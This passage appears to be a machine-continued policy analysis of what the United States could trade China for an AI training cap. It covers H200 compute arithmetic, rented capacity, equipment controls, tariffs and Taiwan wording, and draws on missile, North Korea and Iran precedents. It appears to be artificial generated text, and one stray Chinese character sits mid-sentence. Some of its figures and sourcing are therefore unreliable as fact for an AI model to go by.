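A wasteful concession hurts both sides, because Washington gives up more and Beijing receives less. Officials could not estimate r to one decimal place, but they can often tell which of two concessions has the lower r.

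### Why chips seem expensive to people who expect AGI

How big a concession chips are depends on what the side giving them up thinks AI will become. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this to three questions about whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible futures, and the right policy on chips differs between them.

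In the future where superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, even a narrow lead could be decisive. Sullivan and Feldman would then tighten export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as Washington could enforce them. They also think a mutual restraint agreement would be plausible but fragile because each country could gain by breaking it. They recommend both measures and do not propose trading one for the other.

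An American official who believes in that future would badly want a cap but would hate to give up chips for it. Say she values the cap at 10. She might put the harm from chip licences worth 1 to Beijing at 12, because they would narrow a lead that she thinks could decide everything. She might put the harm from tariff cuts worth 1 to Beijing at 2, mostly from lost revenue and complaints from manufacturers, and her opinion of AGI has little effect on that figure. She should therefore offer tariff cuts instead of chip licences.

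A colleague who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology might put the loss from granting the same licences at 0.5, but he would also care less about the cap. If he values it at 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1, so he could offer chips but not tariff cuts. The people who most want restraint are therefore likely to be the least willing to trade chips for it, and a single administration may include people with both views.

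Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the colleague's case in reply to Sullivan and Feldman. It argues that the 2022 controls rested on the belief that more data, parameters and computing time would keep producing better models. By February 2026, in its view, that method had stalled and leading models had become hard to tell apart. The Chinese company Zhipu had also built a model that was good at coding using only Chinese chips. On this view, strict controls would protect no decisive lead and would give Chinese suppliers the high end of the world's largest chip market.

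The claim about a wall now looks wrong, since Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments within months. The conditional argument still stands, and some supporters of the controls accept it. In *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations briefing held the day after Trump announced the H200 sales, Chris McGuire said that selling the chips would make sense if AI turned out not to matter much.

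But an official who accepted the Brookings argument would ease the controls whether or not China gave anything in return, because he would think the sales were good for the United States. Beijing would have no reason to offer anything for a concession it was going to get anyway. That is roughly what happened with the H200. Rush Doshi, another speaker at the briefing, pointed out that Trump approved the chip weeks after settling the trade truce with Xi, and that the approval was not part of an exchange.

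The official would have somewhat less to worry about in the other futures. If China could catch up because it had good chips of its own, Sullivan and Feldman think American chip controls would be nearly useless, so the United States would lose almost nothing by relaxing them. But China would also concede almost nothing to get American chips. If China caught up by stealing or imitating American models, the controls would still slow it down, and chips would keep some value for both sides. Sullivan and Feldman think a restraint agreement might be more viable when copying is easy, because both governments would fear superintelligence spreading to terrorists and rogue states.

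### How much training a shipment buys

A few chips make no difference to any of this. McGuire himself said that one H200 did not matter but that very large numbers did. The arithmetic shows how many chips count as a large number.

An H200 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A hundred thousand of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁶, enough for three training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A shipment of that size is realistic, since American licences reportedly allow each approved Chinese company up to 100,000 chips (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Earlier reports put the limit at 75,000.

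The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take only about 290 H200 chips 100 days. That many chips would cost about $9 million, based on the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 comparable chips.

The table applies the same calculation to quantities that have come up in practice. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

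| H200s | What the quantity corresponds to | Operations in 90 days | Time to perform 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | The smallest group that can do it in 100 days | 9 × 10²³ | 100 days |
| 750 | Rented capacity that needs no licence under the November rule | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| 10,000 | Chips obtained by one large Chinese company | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 100,000 | One company's largest reported American allowance | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours |
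| 600,000 | Chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 70 minutes |

The bottom rows are theoretical, because nobody would spread such a small run over so many chips. They still show that export controls cannot enforce a cap of 10²⁴. Chinese companies already own enough chips to exceed it many times over, and even the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent them enough chips to exceed it in under six weeks. Inspectors would have to enforce a cap that low, whether or not Nvidia ships more chips.

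With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the size of China's chip stock matters, because breaking the cap within 90 days takes about 32,000 H200s, which would cost around $1 billion. If Washington allowed the sale of 100,000 H200s in exchange for the cap, it would be giving a Chinese company enough chips to break the cap with three training runs at once.

Under either cap, if the agreement collapsed, 100,000 extra chips would let China complete 3 × 10²⁶ more operations in three months. The more likely Washington thinks a collapse is, the more this adds to c.

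A working cap also makes the chips less valuable to Beijing, because Chinese companies could not train a frontier model on them. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than about a race to AGI. If he is right, the chips would keep most of their value to Beijing. A laboratory such as DeepSeek, which talks about AGI, would lose more.

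### Older chips and automated research

Older chips are poorly suited to large training runs, partly because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and every weak chip adds to the traffic. Automated AI research puts less strain on the connections between chips. Each AI system that writes code or plans an experiment can run on a handful of chips, and hundreds of systems can work on different problems without waiting for each other. So a laboratory with slower chips can make up much of the difference by using more of them.

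Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. Chips run models less efficiently than they train them. If an H200 runs this model at a tenth of its peak speed, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, it could produce about 500 tokens a second. If each AI researcher produces 50 tokens a second, one chip supports ten of them and 100,000 chips support a million. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but even 100,000 researchers would be far more than any laboratory employs.

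The H20 would do better at this work than its arithmetic speed suggests. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so the H20's fast memory partly makes up for its slow processor. Rhodium Group warned in 2025 that H20 sales would ease China's shortage of computing capacity for running models, which it considered a more immediate problem for Chinese companies than training.

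AI researchers also need chips for experiments, but many experiments are small. In 90 days, 100,000 H200s could run about 31,000 experiments of 10²² operations each. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, experiments just below that size would need no permission. The draft relies on separate restrictions on research to stop a laboratory from using thousands of small experiments to learn how to train a better model within the cap.

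If a deal limits automated research, Washington cannot assume that old chips are a harmless concession. It would need to know what the chips were being used for, which is hard to tell from outside a data centre. Tariff cuts would avoid this problem.

### What Beijing would give for American chips

Beijing's behaviour suggests that it would not concede much in return for H200s. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. Washington had licensed roughly 750,000, so Beijing was willing to accept perhaps a quarter of them.

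The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August. According to James, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia stopped shipping in November, but Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused delivery even before then (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

The reported size of the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain. At the 2025 price, 600,000 H200s would be worth almost $19 billion, but Financial Express put Nvidia's sales of all licensed chips of that generation to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in October. The rest may have been sold in earlier quarters or through middlemen, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

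Doshi thinks such refusals are a bargaining tactic. When Washington released the H20, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, and within months Washington offered the much better H200. In his view, China turns down chips it can nearly match at home to get ones it cannot make. Mike Horowitz, who also spoke at the briefing, expected Beijing to try for Blackwell next. If Doshi is right, a negotiator should not infer from weak H200 purchases that China has no use for American chips.

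The tactic has not worked a second time. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips to China and the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing kept restricting the H200 through the autumn even though it had little prospect of getting a better chip soon. Protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers explains this better than bargaining does, though Beijing could have both motives.

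Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to China. His claim is unconfirmed, but smuggled and rented chips already make up a large part of China's computing capacity, and companies would hardly go to that trouble if domestic chips were good enough.

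### China's own supply

TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. Foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21% in a year, according to The Korea Times. Market share alone does not show whether China can manage without Nvidia, because both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales during that year. Buyers may be choosing Chinese suppliers because they prefer their products or because they cannot get Nvidia's.

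Output is a better guide, though the estimates vary widely. Rhodium Group reported that American government sources expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while others expected 700,000 or more. Nvidia had shipped over 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July of that year. The H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would be three times the low estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, and each would be better than any chip Huawei was making. McGuire did not expect Huawei to produce a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028, and said its planned 2026 chip would be worse than its 2025 one.

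Chinese engineers have ways to use weaker chips. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, for example, links up to 8,192 Ascend chips so that they work as one computer. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, 2026), written after the annual AI conference in Shanghai, describes the shortage of computing power as a condition that Chinese laboratories now manage rather than a crisis. The laboratories still want more high-end chips, but one that has reorganised its work around scarcity would give up less for relief than one in crisis. If Huawei's production grows, v will fall further.

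A large sale could still change China's position considerably. According to a CFR forecast, the looser American rules could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Most of that increase probably did not happen because Beijing let in so few H200s, but the forecast gives an idea of what an unrestricted sale would be worth.

The effect on the United States would be proportionally smaller. Five American companies owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI, a research group, could trace at the end of 2025. Rhodium Group estimates that American companies will have about six times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2027. If Nvidia sold China chips with half as much computing power as Chinese companies already had, China's total would rise by 50%. If Nvidia had to divert those chips from American customers, the American total would fall by about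 8%, and the American advantage would drop from six times to about 3.7 times.

Whether this is a small concession depends on what Washington is trying to protect. If it只wants enough computing power for its own economy, it loses 8% of that power and increases China's by 50%, which is an excellent trade. If it is in a race with China, it cares about its advantage, which falls by more than a third. Beijing then values each chip highly because it reduces that advantage, which is also why the loss matters to Washington.

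Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that denying China chips protects the American lead at all. It says the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Other estimates in 2026 put the gap at six or seven months, and some of the narrowing may come from Chinese companies training models on rented American chips or on the outputs of American models. Still, if Asia Society is even partly right, American officials overestimate what they would lose by selling chips to China.

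### Renting instead of selling

Washington could rent out computing capacity instead of selling chips, which would lower c. Jessica Brandt argued at the CFR briefing that renting was better because a supplier can cut off access at any time, customers find it harder to divert capacity unnoticed, and every renewal is a new chance to bargain. A data centre's records also show how many chips each customer used and for how long, which would help to reveal a forbidden training run.

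Market evidence suggests that v is high. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented capacity could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, The Vanguard USA reported. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia sells China less than $10 billion of licensed chips a year. The forecast covers all the revenue the rule might prevent, so it is only a rough guide to Chinese demand, but Chinese companies evidently get far more from foreign data centres than from buying H200s legally. Singh cites an Institute for Progress estimate, made before the rule took effect, that remote access could supply a third of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027.

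Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce the company's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its best chips. That weakens the commercial case for relief. It also means that some of the capacity rented to Chinese companies would otherwise go to someone else, perhaps an American laboratory.

Renting chips may suit Beijing better than buying them. It has insisted that companies keep most of their H200s abroad, where the chips help Chinese AI developers without taking sales from Huawei at home. A company with 100,000 H200s in a foreign data centre would be using 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the November threshold. The new American rule threatens the arrangement Beijing chose, so relief from that rule is probably worth more to China than another offer of H200s for the mainland.

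BIS could tailor that relief closely. The rule covers capacity that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Washington could therefore license a named data centre to run finished models for Alibaba, forbid training there, and require the operator to report unusual use. Such conditions would be harder to write into the sale of a chip to be installed in Hangzhou.

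Washington gives up little by renting out computing power because it can withdraw access, but this also makes renting less valuable to Beijing, since a factory that runs on rented computing power stops when the lease ends.

### Memory, equipment and access to factories

China would gain more from the tools for making chips than from the chips themselves. Processors wear out and become obsolete, whereas a machine that makes them can keep producing them for years. Memory falls in between, because each stack goes into only one processor but lets Huawei complete chips it otherwise could not.

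For the same reason, relaxing equipment controls is the largest concession Washington could offer. McGuire said chip controls work only because equipment controls stop China from making for itself the chips Washington refuses to sell. He said in December 2025 that the best American chip was five times better than the best Chinese one and would be about twenty times better in two years. If equipment sales kept that gap from widening, Washington could not undo the effect by cancelling future licences. An official who expects AGI soon would probably refuse to relax these controls, whatever China offered in return.

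Washington would also need help from the Netherlands and Japan to deliver the larger concession. Horowitz worried that those governments would relax their own controls once they saw Washington selling better chips to China. The United States would then make the larger concession without getting anything for it.

A smaller concession would be a promise to keep allowing foreign companies to service China's chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group noted that SMIC relies on companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron for maintenance. The promise would be worth a lot to China while the machines lasted, and the suppliers could end the service by no longer sending engineers. Maintenance would also add less to Chinese capacity than new machines would.

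Taking a company off the Entity List could be a trivial concession or one as large as a concession on equipment, depending on the company. Removing a small manufacturer with no role in AI would give up little, and Beijing could present it as a success. Removing Huawei would be a much larger concession. Rhodium Group reported that Huawei had used two obscure design firms to obtain chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Those components help explain why some estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were more than three times as high as the American government's. Legal access to a factory like TSMC's would therefore be extremely valuable to Huawei.

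Delisting would not provide that access by itself, because separate controls on advanced chips and equipment cover the whole of China. A deal would have to specify which restrictions would be lifted and which would stay. The idea has a loose precedent. Doshi said that Trump, in his first term, offered to lift the controls on Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, to protect a trade deal.

### Tariffs, minerals and Taiwan

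Tariff cuts have the great advantage of not changing China's access to computing power. They reduce US Treasury revenue and expose some American producers to competition, but American importers and consumers benefit, so the net cost to the country may be small. The cuts can be harder politically if the president values tariffs for their own sake.

The proposed tariff cuts are small, and Beijing would hardly give up frontier training for them. The two governments have proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods. If Washington lowered its rate on that amount by ten percentage points, importers would save about $3 billion a year in duties, and Chinese exporters would get only part of the benefit. Washington would need to cut tariffs on far more goods or withdraw a large threatened tariff, though Beijing might regard that withdrawal as the removal of a penalty.

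Minerals matter if China has to compensate the United States. This happens when a is −2 and b is 5, because China gains from the limit. By the same reasoning as before, Beijing's loss from each unit of compensation could then be at most 2.5 times Washington's gain. Mineral licences should easily meet this condition, since Chinese mines and refineries earn money from the exports and American manufacturers have few other suppliers. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledging how far American industry depends on potential adversaries, including China.

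Beijing's real concession would be giving up its threat to stop rare-earth shipments, which Doshi thought it had used twice in 2025 to make Washington retreat. Beijing would give up very little by making a supply promise it could cancel, so Washington should place little value on one. Selling the United States equipment to process its own rare earths would be worth far more, because it would permanently weaken the threat. Beijing would be as reluctant to sell that equipment as Washington is to sell chipmaking machines. The Korea Times reported that Triolo expected China to restrict exports of such equipment further if Washington imposed new controls.

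Political concessions are the hardest to value. Washington says it does not support Taiwanese independence, and Beijing would like it to say it opposes independence. The change would cost no money and give China no chips, but it would alarm Taiwan and could make American allies doubt other US promises. It might also affect computing power, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and anything that made a conflict there more likely would endanger both countries' chip supply.

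Wording on Taiwanese independence is also hard to adjust in small steps. A negotiator who wants to offer slightly less can license 80,000 chips instead of 100,000, but there are few positions between "does not support" and "opposes". Much of the harm would fall on Taiwan, which would have no seat at the talks, so a deal could look good to Washington only because Washington was overlooking that harm.

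These are rough judgements of each payment, for a Washington that expects AGI soon.

| Payment | Cost to the payer | Value to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips | Low for a few thousand, high for 100,000 | Modest for Beijing, higher for Chinese companies |
| Current chips | Very high | High, though some companies seem to have access already |
| Rented capacity | Moderate; Washington can end it | High for companies, lower for a government that fears dependence |
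| Memory and chipmaking equipment | Highest, and lasting | Highest |
| Company delistings | Almost nothing for a minor firm, very high for Huawei | Varies in the same way |
| Tariff cuts | Low | Moderate if they cover enough goods |
| Mineral supplies (from Beijing) | Low, unless Beijing gives up the threat to stop them | High until the United States has other suppliers |
| Wording on Taiwan | High, and partly borne by Taiwan | High |

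If Washington is worried about AGI, it should start with tariff cuts and add licences for rented computing capacity only if those are not enough. The licences could require the data centres to run only finished models and not train new ones. Washington should keep chipmaking equipment out of the offer, since the factories China could build with it would outlast any likely cap. If Washington doubted that AGI was coming, it would reverse much of this order and offer chips first, but it would also be in less of a hurry to reach a deal.

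## Ordering delivery and withdrawal: lessons from earlier bargains

Washington cannot recover a chip once Nvidia has shipped it to Hangzhou, but a Chinese laboratory that has accepted a training cap can exceed the cap the day after the last shipment arrives. Washington therefore has good reason to withhold chips until it has seen some restraint.

Beijing would take a risk too. If Chinese laboratories held back for a year and Washington then cancelled the remaining licences, China could not recover the lost year. The loss would be smaller under a mutual cap, since American laboratories would have held back as well, but China might also have admitted inspectors in return for chips it never received.

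The two governments could reduce these risks by delivering the chips in batches, renting them out, tracking their location, or agreeing in advance that lifted restrictions will return after a breach. Negotiators have tried staged payments and automatic penalties in bargains over missiles and nuclear material, with mixed results.

### A schedule for 100,000 chips

Suppose Washington licenses 100,000 H200s in return for a promise that no Chinese laboratory will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Nvidia ships 25,000 chips at the start of each quarter, provided inspectors have found no breach. How well this schedule works depends on how reliably inspectors can detect breaches. The table excludes chips China already has.

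| Delivery | Chips delivered so far | Chips still to come | Time the delivered chips need for a 10²⁶-operation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 116 days |
| 2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 3 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 39 days |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0 | 29 days |

If China broke the cap after the third delivery, Washington could withhold the last 25,000 chips, but China would keep the 75,000 already delivered. If Chinese companies were instead renting those 75,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, the operator could cut off access to all of them.

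Quarterly inspections also look too slow. The first 25,000 chips could not finish a forbidden run before the next delivery, but 50,000 could. An inspector who came every 90 days might arrive after the run had ended. By the end of the year, inspectors would have to come at least every four weeks or monitor the chips continuously. China's existing chips would further shorten the time needed for a run.

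Equal deliveries give Beijing less reason to comply as the year goes on. If breaking the cap is worth as much to Beijing as 40,000 chips, it should comply after the first delivery, when cheating would forfeit 75,000 chips, and after the second, when it would forfeit 50,000. After the third, cheating would forfeit only 25,000 and becomes the better choice.

Washington could instead ship 10,000 chips, then 15,000, 25,000 and 50,000. After the third delivery, China would have 50,000 chips and could still lose the other 50,000 by breaking the deal. But Beijing would have to trust Washington for longer, because after nine months of restraint it would have only half of the chips it was promised.

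Neither schedule helps after the last delivery, when Washington has no more chips to withhold. A cap meant to last ten years needs deliveries that continue for about as long. Since chips become obsolete, Washington could promise a modest number of newer ones every year, and China would lose access to them if it broke the cap.

### Rented chips, tracked chips and snapback

Renting out chips limits the damage to what a laboratory can do before someone notices. If an operator took two weeks to spot a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations on 75,000 chips, the laboratory would have completed a little over a third of it. The laboratory could save the partly trained model and finish it on other chips, so cutting off access would slow it down but not undo its progress.

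Beijing would worry that Washington might cut off access for reasons unrelated to AI. The contract could allow the operator to end the service only after inspectors reported a breach. But an operator that needed American licences for its next chips would find it hard to refuse a request from Washington.

Chips that report their location would give Washington slightly more leverage after a sale, because before approving each delivery it could check that earlier chips were still in the data centres that had ordered them. Each chip would hold a secret key. A server would send the chip a random number and time how long it took to sign the number with its key and send it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes one millisecond must come from a chip within 150 kilometres of the server.

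The server would receive no information about what the chips were computing. A remote off switch would solve more of Washington's problem, because it would let the seller disable chips it had already sold. But Chinese regulators have already questioned the security of the H20, and Beijing would be very unlikely to build an industry on chips that a foreign government could turn off.

A snapback clause automatically restores lifted restrictions if the other side breaks its commitments. It works best on ongoing concessions, such as tariff cuts, rented capacity or the servicing of chipmaking machines. For chip sales, it stops future shipments but does not recover chips already delivered.

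BIS can already withdraw licences quickly, so a withdrawal clause would be useful mainly for settling in advance what counts as a breach and who decides whether one has happened. Washington and Beijing disagreed about both for much of the 1990s.

### Satellite launches for missile limits, 1991–2002

The closest precedent for a chip deal involves the same two governments and American export licences. American companies wanted to launch their satellites on Chinese rockets. Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles and missile technology, especially to Pakistan and Iran, and offered satellite licences and sanctions relief in return.

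The standard for the limits came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines on exporting missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China was not a member. According to *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002), the United States sanctioned Chinese companies in June 1991 for sending Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile that exceeds the guidelines. The sanctions restricted exports of satellites and supercomputers. China promised to follow the guidelines, and Washington waived the sanctions in March 1992. A former CIA official later testified that China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992.

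Washington imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over M-11 equipment, and a second exchange followed. Under the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the United States would first lift the 1993 sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR threshold to any country. Washington waived the sanctions four weeks after the statement.

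Washington could risk going first because it could reimpose the sanctions, and the State Department pointed out that American law would require this if China exported such missiles again. Shipping chips first would be much riskier.

In the 1994 statement, China also accepted that the ban covered any missile "inherently capable" of the range and payload, whatever the maker advertised or had demonstrated. An AI agreement would face the same question of measurement, and could likewise count what a data centre is able to train, without relying on what its owner says it is for.

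But the Chinese promise covered only complete missiles, not the means of making them, and the United States and China had left components for later talks. Kan recounts reports that China supplied Pakistan with blueprints and equipment for a missile factory, on which construction allegedly began in 1995. A laboratory under a training cap could similarly use its spare chips for automated research that the cap did not mention.

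Washington was also slow to say that China had broken its word. The CIA publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s. The State Department replied that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided whether to impose the heavier sanctions the law prescribed for complete missiles. The department reached a finding in November 2000, eight years after the reported delivery, and said the same day that it would waive the penalty.

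Part of the delay may have been a real dispute about evidence, but American companies also had a lot to lose. When officials considered sanctions in 1996 over Chinese sales to Pakistan's nuclear programme, they had to weigh the effect on Boeing and Westinghouse, which had business in China. A finding that China had broken a training cap would also cost Nvidia and its suppliers money. If a deal left that decision to officials who also promote American exports, they would probably find few violations.

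The concession may even have improved China's missiles. Kan's *China* (2003) explains that China's Long March rockets share their boosters with its intercontinental missiles. After a rocket carrying an American-made satellite exploded in 1996, the satellite companies Loral and Hughes allegedly told China what they had learned about the cause. Loral denied advising China on how to fix the rocket, but it later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the government's case. Hughes and Boeing, which had since bought Hughes's satellite-making unit, agreed to pay $32 million. China lost rockets in 1992, 1995 and 1996, then reported 27 consecutive successful launches through 2002.

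The launch record shows why critics disliked the arrangement, though it does not prove that American advice made the difference. Chips have the same defect, and it is more serious. Any help that satellite contracts gave China's missile engineers was accidental, whereas AI chips are used for the same training that a cap is meant to limit.

The largest exchange came on 21 November 2000. China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of the missile-related goods it would control. *State Department Statement on China's Missile Policy* (Boucher) said that in return Washington would waive sanctions for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, resume processing satellite-launch licences, and discuss extending a trade agreement on launches. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic 2000)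 described the pledge as a step forward in a long American effort.

Washington had learned from the earlier rounds. It agreed to process the licences but not necessarily to approve them, and the waiver did not cover future transfers (Washington File, *Excerpts of Boucher Statement*, 2000). Washington could therefore take back most of what it had conceded.

It did so within ten months. American officials believed that Chinese companies were still sending missile parts to Pakistan, and the Washington Times reported 12 shipments in the first months of 2001. The United States protested in July, held unsatisfactory talks in August and imposed sanctions on a Chinese metals company on 1 September. Under American law, the sanctions blocked satellite exports to China's whole aerospace industry for two years.

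The two sides had never agreed whether the promise applied to contracts that Chinese companies had already signed. "The agreement is for the future, not the past," a Chinese official said in a report quoted by the Arms Control Association. Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted China to deal with the old contracts before satellite exports could resume (Arms Control Association, 2001). An AI agreement could fail on the same point, so its drafters would have to specify what happens to training runs that began before the signing and to chips ordered but not delivered.

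China published its missile export rules in August 2002, 21 months after promising them and shortly before a summit. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that the rules lacked the MTCR's strong presumption against exporting the most capable missiles. At the end of 2002, US sanctions were still in force and China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000. Washington added more sanctions in 2003.

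The bargaining still seems to have achieved something. American government reports indicate that China has stopped transferring complete missile systems, though Chinese companies continued to supply parts to Iran, Pakistan and others, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. It is hard to say how much of the change Washington's concessions caused, because China also wanted better relations and a respectable reputation.

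Missile exports were easier to give up than frontier AI would be. The missiles went to other countries, so by ending the exports China lost income and influence but kept its own arsenal. The missiles also had to cross a border, which gave intelligence agencies a chance to see them. Washington still needed eight years to make a finding about crated missiles at a Pakistani air base, so a finding about a training run inside China could also take a long time.

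### Oil and reactors for a nuclear freeze, 1994–2006

Two and a half weeks after the 1994 missile statement, the United States made a more carefully staged bargain with North Korea. The United States wanted North Korea to close a working reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium for bombs, a partly built plant for extracting the plutonium, and two larger reactors under construction.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, circulated the text to its members as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). North Korea would freeze the plants within a month and let the agency monitor them. The United States would begin delivering heavy fuel oil within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy North Korea gave up. It would also arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb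 material, by a target date of 2003.

The most sensitive steps came late and in a fixed order. Once a significant part of the reactor project was complete, North Korea would have to let inspectors check whether it had declared all its nuclear material before it could receive the key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling the old plants when the new reactors were complete.

| Stage | North Korea's step | American step |
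|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze the plants and admit monitors | Begin oil deliveries |
| Supply contract signed | Allow inspections at sites outside the freeze | Begin the reactor project |
| Significant part of the reactors built | Account for all nuclear material | Then deliver key nuclear components |
| Reactors complete | Finish dismantling the old plants | End oil deliveries after the first reactor |

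An AI exchange could follow the same order. Rented computing capacity would take the place of the oil and be supplied for as long as the freeze lasted. Washington would hold back anything lasting, such as chipmaking equipment, until China had accounted for its large data centres. If the deal failed early, each side would have made only concessions that it could stop.

The freeze lasted about eight years, which is a long time in AI. The United States, Japan and South Korea created the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out their side. Oil deliveries reached 500,000 tons a year from 1996, and their annual cost rose from about $30 million to over $100 million, according to a June briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2002). The administration had to find that money every year. Because the commitment was to a fixed quantity of oil, it became more expensive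 as oil prices rose, and a promise of a fixed amount of computing capacity would carry the same risk.

The reactors fell far behind schedule, and by 2002 estimates of when the first would operate ranged from 2008 to well beyond 2010. Since North Korea did not have to account for its past material until much of the project was complete, the delay postponed the inspections Washington wanted most. Staging protects each side from giving too much too early, but one late step holds up all the steps after it.

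In October 2002 the United States disclosed that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The freeze had closed the plutonium plants, but the Agreed Framework dealt with enrichment only indirectly, by requiring North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned it. American officials believed that Pakistan had supplied centrifuges in return for North Korean missiles.

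KEDO suspended the oil deliveries from December 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen plants. It had expelled the inspectors by the end of the month, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended the reactor project in December 2003 and ended it in May 2006.

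Cutting off the oil was an easy way to punish North Korea for cheating on enrichment, but it did not bring the country back into compliance. It also removed North Korea's reason to keep the plutonium freeze, so Washington gave up a limit that had been working and that it could still monitor. A smaller penalty, such as slower deliveries, might have kept the inspectors at Yongbyon, though the administration already distrusted the agreement and might not have wanted to save it.

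The same choice could arise with AI. Suppose inspectors confirmed that China was observing a training cap, but an intelligence agency found a hidden programme of automated research. If Washington ended all rented access in response, China could abandon the cap too. Drafters could tie a separate concession to each limit, so that a breach of one limit would not cancel the other.

North Korea is a poor model for China in other respects. It was small, isolated and short of energy, and it had nothing like China's control over rare earths. It also promised to close its nuclear plants while the United States gave up none of its own. China would almost certainly insist on a cap that also bound American laboratories, which would give China a reason to comply even after the concessions ended.

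### Sanctions relief for nuclear limits, 2015–2025

The Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, required Iran to limit its nuclear program before receiving sanctions relief. Iran reached the deal in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer, and would hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, it would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

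Iran had to carry out its first steps before it received the main sanctions relief. It sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and filled the core of a planned reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. Iran could then sell oil more freely and regained access to tens of billions of dollars held abroad.

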